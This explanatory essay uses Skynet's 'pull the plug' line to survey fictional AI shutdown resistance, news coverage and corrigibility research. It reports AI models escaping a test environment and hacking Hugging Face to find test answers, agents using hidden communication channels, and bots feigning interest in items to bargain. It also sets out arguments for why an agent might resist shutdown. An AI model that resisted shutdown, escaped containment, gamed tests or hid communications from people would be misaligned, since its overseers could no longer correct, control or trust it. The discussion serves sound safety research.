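# Skynet's line "In a panic, they try to pull the plug" and the idea of switching off AI

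## What happens in the Terminator 2 scene

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* is a 1991 American science fiction film, directed by James Cameron and written by Cameron and William Wisher. Its villain is Skynet, a military computer system that controls the United States' nuclear missiles. Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when the people in charge of it try to switch it off. The film describes their attempt in one line of dialogue: "In a panic, they try to pull the plug." It was the highest-grossing film released that year, and the line has become a familiar way to describe what might happen if people tried to turn off an advanced artificial intelligence. Politicians and journalists still refer to this scenario, and AI researchers have studied the question it raises, both in theory and in experiments.

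Researchers call Skynet's behaviour shutdown resistance, meaning anything an AI system does that prevents or delays its being switched off. The term covers a missile launch as well as a program that quietly edits the script meant to stop it. It leaves open why the system behaves that way, which matters here because people disagree about Skynet's reasons.

### The conversation in the car

A robot describes the attempt to pull the plug years before it is due to happen, and the film never shows it. In 2029 Skynet is at war with a human resistance led by John Connor, and it sends a robot assassin back in time to kill him as a boy. The resistance sends back a reprogrammed T-800 (Arnold Schwarzenegger) to protect him. The T-800 and John break John's mother, Sarah, out of a psychiatric hospital. According to the film-history site Filmsite, the conversation about Skynet comes after this escape, as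 the three head south towards Mexico in a stolen station wagon. Sarah asks who builds Skynet, and the T-800 tells her.

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for university teachers that uses the scene as a case study, prints the exchange speaker by speaker. The T-800 gives the events in this order:

- Within a few months Miles Dyson, director of special projects at a company named Cyberdyne Systems, creates a revolutionary microprocessor.
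- Within three years Cyberdyne is the largest supplier of military computers. Its machines fly the stealth bombers without crews and with a perfect record.
- The Skynet Funding Bill passes.
- On 4 August 1997 the system goes online, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". Skynet starts to learn "at a geometric rate".
- At 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August it becomes self-aware.
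- The operators panic and try to pull the plug.

Sarah then breaks in with "Skynet fights back." The T-800 answers "Yes" and adds that Skynet launches its missiles at Russia. People who quote the scene from memory tend to attribute the whole passage to the T-800. The difference matters a little, because the phrase that makes Skynet sound like a cornered animal comes from Sarah, who is frightened and has spent years dreading this war. The T-800 agrees with her, but its own account is a list of dates and actions.

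Nobody in the car explains who "they" are, what the plug is, or how close the operators come to succeeding. The T-800 also mentions no hostile act by Skynet before the attempt. The system has run for twenty-five days, and the bombers that came before it had performed perfectly. In the T-800's account, self-awareness alone sets off the panic. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* asks students what "self-awareness" could mean if it scared the creators that much, and whether some other new ability would eventually have scared them anyway.

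### Why Skynet fires at Russia

The film came out in July 1991, as the Cold War was ending, and John is puzzled that Skynet would target Russia. "Aren't they our friends now?" he asks. The T-800 replies that Skynet knows "the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies over here".

Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterattack on the people trying to switch it off, who are in the United States. Its missiles already have targets in Russia, and Russia is ready to retaliate with its own. Russian commanders who see warheads coming can't tell that a computer fired them against its owners' wishes, so they respond as they would to any American strike. Their missiles kill Skynet's operators and almost everyone else who could help disconnect it. Good relations between the two governments make no difference once the warheads are in the air. The T-800's explanation omits one step, that Skynet's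 own hardware has to survive the Russian attack.

Skynet is therefore exploiting deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* blames the power that people gave Skynet more than its intelligence. It argues that the builders should not have given Skynet the arsenal because they could not foresee what it would do in untested circumstances. The T-800's chronology supports that view. Humans leave the chain of command on 4 August, more than three weeks before anything goes wrong, and without the missiles a self-aware Skynet would have had little to fight with. Skynet's intelligence still matters, because its plan works only if it can predict what a foreign military will do.

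The same guide discusses whether a built-in rule could have prevented the war. It uses the example of the "Zeroth Law" that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole. A Skynet under that law would never launch its missiles, so it could not deter an enemy who knew this. However well Skynet was programmed, any rule strict enough to stop its attack would also have made it unfit for the job the military bought it to do. The guide suggests that the fault may lie in the policy of mutual assured destruction itself.

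### The plug in the other Terminator films

The shutdown attempt first appears in the second film. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier the resistance sends back to protect Sarah, tells her about defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says the system "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and settled on extermination "in a microsecond". He mentions neither panicking operators nor an attempt to shut the system down. Summaries of the series often mistakenly place the shutdown attempt in the first film.

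The two accounts differ on who moves first. In Reese's, Skynet attacks because it expects to be attacked or shut down, while in the T-800's, it responds to an attempt already under way. Both could be true if Skynet came to see everyone as a threat because the first people it dealt with tried to turn it off. No character makes that connection, though, and Reese is a weak witness on the point because he grew up after the war and introduces the story with "they say".

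In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet uses a computer virus to trick the American military into granting it autonomy, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film. The virus is Skynet itself, so when the officers send Skynet to clean up their networks, they are unwittingly ordering it to delete itself. Skynet turns the military's own robots on them. John Connor sets out to destroy the system's core and discovers that there isn't one. Skynet is software running on computers all over the world, so there is no single place where anyone could switch it off.

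In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), Skynet leaks a radio signal that supposedly disables its machines. When the resistance's commanders test it, the signal leads one of Skynet's aircraft to their submarine, and they die. Over eighteen years of sequels, people first reach for the off switch too late, then have no off switch at all, and finally are lured into a trap by a fake one.

### Earlier machines without a safe off switch

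Cameron and Wisher used an old idea. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of every inhabited planet and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. A man leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch in the on position.

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has the best-known case before Skynet of people trying to switch off an AI. Two astronauts talk privately about disconnecting HAL 9000, the computer that runs their ship. HAL reads their lips and kills one of them, along with the crew members in hibernation. The survivor then disconnects HAL module by module, but by then everyone else aboard is dead. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the designers seal an American defence computer inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can disable it, and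 then find that they can't either. When the president cuts its link to its Soviet counterpart, the computers fire missiles until the humans restore the connection.

*WarGames* (1983) comes closest to the scene in *Terminator 2*. After some missile crews would not turn their keys in a drill, the Air Force has given the launch decision to a computer at NORAD, the command centre for North American air defence. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing with real missiles and starts working out the launch codes. The general in charge wants to unplug it. An adviser tells him that this would make things worse, because the computers in the silos would treat the loss of contact as the destruction of NORAD, follow their last instructions and launch.

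In *WarGames*, too, people have handed the missiles over to computers, and pulling the plug would mean nuclear war. The launch would follow from a safeguard that engineers built so that an enemy could not win by destroying the command centre, not from a machine trying to stay on. This makes it the more plausible of the two disasters, because it requires only a rule for what the silo computers do when they lose contact with the centre, while Skynet's counter-attack requires a machine that cares, in some sense, about staying on. *WarGames* reached cinemas in June 1983. The fourth draft of Cameron's script for the first *Terminator* is dated 20 April 1983, so the two projects took shape at about the same time.

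### Hatred or self-preservation

People who work on the risks of AI have often objected to the film. One complaint is that it teaches audiences to expect machines that hate them. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued this on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, after the host played a clip from *Terminator 2*. She said that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator* and that the subject had suffered from stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come out shooting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, complained in a 2018 interview with Sam Harris about journalists who illustrate every article with a picture of the Terminator. He said that no serious person was proposing that computers would spontaneously acquire "a terminal desire to do un-nice things to humans".

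The pseudonymous writer skluug quotes both of them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject, and replies that they have the films wrong because Skynet does not hate anyone. In the 1984 film it sees people as a threat, and in the 1991 film it fights back when they try to turn it off. skluug sees self-preservation as the motive in both films, and the plot as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

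The dialogue supports skluug on hatred. Neither Reese nor the T-800 attributes any feeling to Skynet. The nearest they come is "threat" and "enemies", words a general could use about people he has never met. The robots are just as cold. In *Terminator*, the April draft of the script, Cameron (1983) has the assassin repeat a street gang's greeting "without inflection" and then demand clothes from one of the three men. When he refuses, it strikes him down. It does the same to the leader, who pulls a knife, and the third man starts undressing. A review in *Entertainment Weekly*, *Terminator 2* (1991), said the series' underlying joke was that these murderous robots "aren't at all malevolent in intent" and are simply carrying out a mission at any cost.

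Piper's version has some basis, however. Skynet hunts survivors for decades after the bombs fall, and viewers can easily take that for hatred. A system trying to survive might do the same, since any survivor could try again to shut it down. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet has a face and a voice, and tells the heroes that "mankind pays lip service to peace", which is much closer to a grudge. Yudkowsky's remark was also about the impression that magazine illustrations leave, which could be misleading even if the screenplay is not.

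The second half of skluug's claim is shakier. Self-preservation is instrumental when a system stays in operation to reach some other goal, rather than because it values survival for its own sake or hates the people trying to stop it. Calling Skynet's behaviour instrumental requires naming that goal, and neither speech does. HAL, which skluug also cites, is a better example, because it turns on the crew in the belief that a shutdown would put the mission at risk. The audience has to guess at Skynet's goal. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that Skynet may have reacted exactly as designed, by defending against all attacks. This fits Reese's remark about "the other side", which suggests a system built to look for threats abroad that then began to find them at home. It also requires a badly written goal, since bringing Russian missiles down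 on the United States would be a complete failure for a computer ordered to defend the country, but not for one ordered to defend itself or its network.

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* pairs the Skynet scene with *Robot & Frank* (2012), a gentler film in which self-preservation is explicitly instrumental. A care robot urges an old man, Frank, to eat properly, and says that if he dies, its owners will send it back to the warehouse and wipe its memory. Frank gives in. The robot later admits that it said this only to coerce him into looking after his health, which is its goal, and that it does not care whether anyone erases its memory. At the end, it persuades Frank to wipe its memory to keep himself out of prison.

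Skynet lacks corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. The T-800 in *Terminator 2* comes closer. In the last scene it explains that the chip in its head could be used to build Skynet again, and asks Sarah to lower it into a vat of molten steel because it cannot destroy itself. This is still not quite corrigibility, because the T-800 goes into the steel after concluding that its mission requires it, while John, whose orders it is supposed to follow, is in tears telling it to stay.

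## How the image appears in politics and the news

Politicians and journalists have used the image of pulling the plug on an AI both to reassure people and to alarm them. Barack Obama, then president, meant to reassure when he joked to *Wired* in October 2016 that someone should stand near the power cord and pull it in time.

### Obama's power cord

Obama made the remark in a conversation with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, which *Wired* put online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Reporters thought of the films straight away, and Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) opens with the question of how much the president thinks about Skynet, to which the answer was not much. Obama had told his national security staff not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer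 systems. According to Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA*, his science advisers had given him the impression that science-fiction AI was still a "reasonably long way away".

The suggestion was a joke, but many people make it seriously. It assumes that the AI has a single plug, that someone can tell when the AI becomes dangerous, and that the person by the cord is free to pull it.

Today, a company that offers a large AI model runs many copies of it at once in several data centres. Cutting the power to one building stops the copies there, along with anything else the building was running, but leaves the others going. It is easier for the company to stop offering the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when security concerns forced it to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). So a widely used AI can have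 something like a single switch, as long as every copy is where the company put it.

Switching off an AI becomes difficult once copies have spread to computers that the company does not control. This is roughly the position in *Terminator 3*, where Skynet has no central core. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and identifies three possible options that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and worldwide.

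One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to hit the whole contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to do the same to a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might retaliate. That would be much the same war as in *Terminator 2*, but started by the people trying to switch off the AI.

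Another option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI cannot spread or coordinate. Vermeer thinks the most practical target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But other computers store the addresses too, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer judges a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

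He puts no dollar figure on this, but he lists banking, public safety, traffic control, industrial machinery and the armed forces among the things that depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The last option is to release other programs against the AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the AI might also be impossible for people to control. He would like the programs that use up computing power to have their own kill switch, but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

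Vermeer's extreme scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, but it shows how much depends on timing. Obama's plan works while the system is still in a known place, so the person by the power cord has to recognise the danger before the system spreads.

The joke's second assumption is its weakest. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants play senior American officials responding to an imagined crisis, and in one of them rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Officials who can't yet tell a rogue AI from a foreign government don't know whose systems to switch off. A similar real case occurred on a smaller scale in July 2026. OpenAI's security alarm went off eight days after its own models had broken into another company's servers.

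Whoever can switch off an AI system is not entirely free to do so, because it would also cut off everyone who relies on the system, and they may have to act before knowing whether the alarm is real. This was a small concern for a laboratory program in 2016, but *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press article (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), cites a Stanford study reporting that nearly 53% of the world's population took up generative AI within three years.

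### "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI"

In the summer of 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had become alarmed by an AI and shut it down. Wehner (2017) wrote in *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* that two bots had begun talking in a language humans couldn't decipher and that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system". The story was written for the technology site BGR, and Fox News also carried it.

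The headline uses "panic", "pull" and "plug" in the same order as the film's line. This doesn't prove copying, since "panic" and "pull the plug" are both common expressions, and a headline writer could easily combine them without thinking of Skynet. In the headline, Facebook's engineers also succeed in pulling the plug, whereas Skynet's operators only try to.

In the experiment, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of bots haggled over how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, which added up to ten points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations between people paid to take part. These bots wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries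 things out and does more of whatever earns it points.

The bots earned points for what they won in the deal, such as the hats, and none for good English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might repeat a word five times to mean it wanted five of something. One of the famous lines, "i i can i i i everything else", meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

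The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so a private shorthand was no use to them. The bots drifted into it when both were learning at once. The researchers therefore froze one bot at the stage where it still imitated people and let the other practise against it. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they also gave the learner a round of training on human conversations. Lewis and colleagues described the problem and its solution in the original paper, published in mid-June. Wehner wrote of "the events of this weekend", but both had been public for weeks by the time of the headlines.

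The paper also contains a finding that might have deserved a worried headline, though the coverage concentrated on the gibberish. Without being programmed to deceive, some of the bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later in return for something they valued.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI*, republished from the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces how the story grew. Facebook described its research on the bots in a blog post on 14 June. A month later, in an article on AIs inventing languages, the design site Co.Design printed the bots' odd exchange and correctly reported that Facebook had made them go back to English. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible on 24 July, and Musk replied that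 Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. The bots now fitted into a public quarrel, and on 29 July the website Inquisitr connected them with Skynet. Tech Times picked this up, an Indian news agency relied on Tech Times, and many Indian outlets relied on the agency.

By 1 August, the British tabloid *The Sun* was asking whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* cited both examples and commented, "Skynet this ain't." Batra had complained on Facebook on 31 July that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". His colleague Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis said the team had stopped the experiments in which the English went wrong, but added that if this counts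 as shutting down an AI, researchers do it every time they stop a job on a computer.

The story came back in February 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. Some agents appeared to ask for private channels hidden from humans, and news outlets again warned of a secret language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Batra, who said it was like watching the "same movie play out over and over again". He pointed out that the agents' training data probably included coverage of his own experiment. A researcher who investigated the three most popular screenshots found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

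Kahn saw some basis for the worry, writing that agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow. Within months, OpenAI found some of its agents exchanging messages through an unintended channel.

### "Skynet Day"

Those agents were involved in the incident that gave 22 July 2026 the name "Skynet Day". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Logan Graham, who leads a team at its rival Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, called it "the first true AI safety incident".

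Skynet Day, 22 July, is the date when most people heard about the break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got in on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

Kellman and Bahr present the name "Skynet" as new shorthand and retell the film to explain it. In their account, Skynet goes online, becomes self-aware and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike. They mention that it sees humanity as a threat and acts to preserve itself, but they leave out the operators' panic and attempt to pull the plug. Without those, nobody in the story has threatened Skynet, and the plot is about an AI breaking loose. Kellman and Bahr also frame it that way, writing that the question all along has been, "What if it breaks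 out?"

The shortened version suits the incident better than the full one would. Nobody was trying to switch the models off when they broke out, and OpenAI's evidence is that they were fixated on solving the test. When people did intervene, the results were mixed. In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents were using to reach the internet, but they were back online within days. A model can get around a barrier like that without aiming to stay switched on, though. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later deactivated the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible. It does not report any resistance to either step. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the company paused another model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

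OpenAI could stop its models, but it was slow to notice that it should. In late May, seven weeks before the alarm, one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the people handling the July problems did not grasp what this meant. Under a new rule in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This fixes part of what was wrong with Obama's plan, because the person by the cord no longer has to be sure of the danger before pulling it. The company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

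### Whether the film changes what people think

American officials have borrowed the film's vocabulary too. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the country's second-highest military officer, used "the Terminator conundrum" to mean machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. Supporters of autonomous weapons often complain that films have frightened the public, and that campaigners exploit that fear by calling the weapons "killer robots".

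The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint in a study published in 2018, which they summarise for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also varied whether the weapons were called "killer robots".

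Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and even more strongly when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but it is hard to say what causes it, because they could not control who had watched the films, and those who had may differ from others in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence, because they set the order themselves. It suggests that reminding fans of the films shifts their answers, at least for a moment.

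This evidence concerns science fiction in general and opinions about weapons. Neither survey tested the line about pulling the plug or measured whether people thought an AI could be switched off, so they are not evidence that *Terminator 2* taught the public to fear or trust an off switch.

The image of pulling the plug can suggest either that switching off an AI is easy or that trying to do so is dangerous. In Obama's joke and the Facebook headline, someone sees trouble, pulls the plug, and the trouble stops. In the film, trying to pull the plug starts the war. *If A.I. starts to go off the rails* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a *New Yorker* cover that falls somewhere in between, in which a man in a lab coat pulls as hard as he can at a plug that won't come out. People who believe unplugging is easy may see little need to prepare, while those who believe it would start a war may be afraid to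 act even while a shutdown would still be simple.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. The pollsters surveyed 1,007 people online in June 2026. Support was nearly as high among Republicans (83%) as among Democrats (88%), and lowest among people under 35 (74%). The result probably overstates support somewhat, because the pollsters asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and gave no opposing argument, as they did for most of their policy questions. They also didn't say what kind of switch they meant or ask whether it would work, so people could agree whether they thought unplugging an AI would be easy or expected it to fight back.

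## Would an AI have a reason to resist being switched off?

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote him in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask how hard that would be. Some people have argued that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody had programmed it to value its own survival, but the usual reply is that almost any goal would give it a reason.

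### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, one of the authors of *The Off-Switch Game*, makes this reply with a robot that has to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument has four steps:

1. The robot has a goal and chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can usually do more for the goal while it is running than after someone has switched it off.
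3. So a shutdown would usually set the goal back.
4. If the robot knows this and can prevent the shutdown cheaply enough, its goal gives it a reason to do so.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI would have a reason to resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes the argument with the example of a chess robot, which should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. He says his nine-year-old nephew explains this to friends easily, while some adults at his lectures have shouted at him about it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the general version of the argument, called instrumental convergence, from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

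The argument only requires the machine to take into account that people can switch it off. This may be a fact like any other, such as how long its battery lasts, and the machine doesn't have to become self-aware as Skynet does. Some programs don't take shutdown into account at all. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which has no information about whether people can shut it down and couldn't stop them anyway.

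A machine could resist being switched off without hating anyone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose builder keeps trying to unplug it. If the robot expects him to keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the agent, and this one doesn't count the builder's life.

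But the reason to resist may be weak. If a second robot would bring the coffee anyway, switching off the first doesn't stop the coffee from arriving. Thorstad adds that a machine may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one of them. An action that helps with one goal might then harm the whole set, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how much each one counts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested Bostrom's idea with decision theory and found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. The lean towards preserving its desires gives the agent a reason to resist reprogramming, and so to resist a shutdown if reprogramming would follow.

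### Corrigibility, and why a reward for shutting down is not enough

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build a powerful machine with no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
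- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Those systems must be corrigible too.

Obeying an off button is not enough, because a machine that stops every time someone presses it could still talk people out of pressing it, or build a second machine that has no button.

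An obvious solution, rewarding the machine for shutting down, can give it a reason to influence whether people press the button. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that scores points for its normal work while the button is unpressed and a fixed number of points for shutting down once someone presses it. They proved that the shutdown reward can be too small or too large. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 points. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is worth 200, the agent gains by getting them to press it, for example by behaving so alarmingly that they have to shut it down.

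In this simple case the programmers can set the two values equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Soares and colleagues distrust penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would still benefit from misleading people has a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, which a sensible designer wouldn't do. They wanted a machine that never has an incentive to deceive people or block the button, but none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

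### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their off-switch game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

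Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the human is worth 4 points more than acting, because the human blocks the bad action and allows the good one. A robot that disabled its switch would lose those points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

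People make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking some good actions lowers the average value of deferring by 6*e*, and allowing some bad ones lowers it by another 4*e*, so deferring is now worth 6 − 10*e*. With a 10% error rate that is 5 points, still well above the 2 points for acting at once. At 40%, both options are worth 2 points.

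That 40% is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, so in this example it should defer as long as the human errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human, and loses 10*e* by deferring to a fallible one.

Sometimes a robot would be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The danger is that an overconfident machine would treat adults like the toddler. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, since a machine with no information about what people want is of little use to them.

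The robot also has to be unsure whether its goal is right, not only how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues had already given the example of a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only how to do so. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It would learn nothing from their protests about whether satisfaction was the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only by watching whether the human uses the switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

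### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's dog

The philosopher Thornley does not assume that the machine is trying to serve anyone. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent a press when it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause one when it prefers the button pressed.

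The theorem is useful because of its conditions, even though its conclusion seems almost too obvious to need proof. An agent that has a preference about the button and still leaves it alone must break at least one of them. Most of the conditions seem to require only basic good sense, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring better odds of a better outcome. The most doubtful one is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards.

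Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent would rarely lack a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have six possible short lives, in which it discovers from zero to five facts, and six possible long ones. If it always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. Thornley's third theorem adds that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

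Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than not. When Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog does, because he prefers to comply once asked. In Thorstad's view, a request could change the agent's choice in two ways.

People rarely demand an emergency shutdown without a reason, so the request should make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. The off-switch game relies on this mechanism, which can work even if the agent doesn't mind tampering with buttons. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer complying with a request to defying it, in which case Thornley's doubtful condition doesn't hold.

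Thorstad also argues that showing an AI would resist shutdown doesn't show it would cause a catastrophe. A coffee robot that resists being switched off is a nuisance. His dog doesn't always obey, he writes, but "he will not eat me". For the shutdown problem to support fears of human extinction, an agent would have to keep resisting even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe and people had emphatically told it so. Such a catastrophe would also set back many of the goals an agent might have.

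Developers would have to train an agent to respect requests, and Thornley gives two reasons to doubt that they could rely on the result. First, the agent might learn too narrow a lesson. If it is punished for blocking the shutdown button, it might learn not to block it, but still make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Second, the lesson might be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but fails when the agent meets a much bigger opportunity than any it has seen before. A defender of Thornley's view could add that an agent that merely prefers to obey might arrange for nobody to make a request, whereas one that sees a request as useful information would want to hear it.

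Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave the button alone, and he can't have it if there is even a modest chance of a gap in the agent's training. Thorstad is answering people who use the shutdown problem to argue that catastrophe is a serious prospect. They have to show that the gap is likely and that it would matter in the worst cases. His criticism weakens their argument more than it weakens the case for working on off switches.

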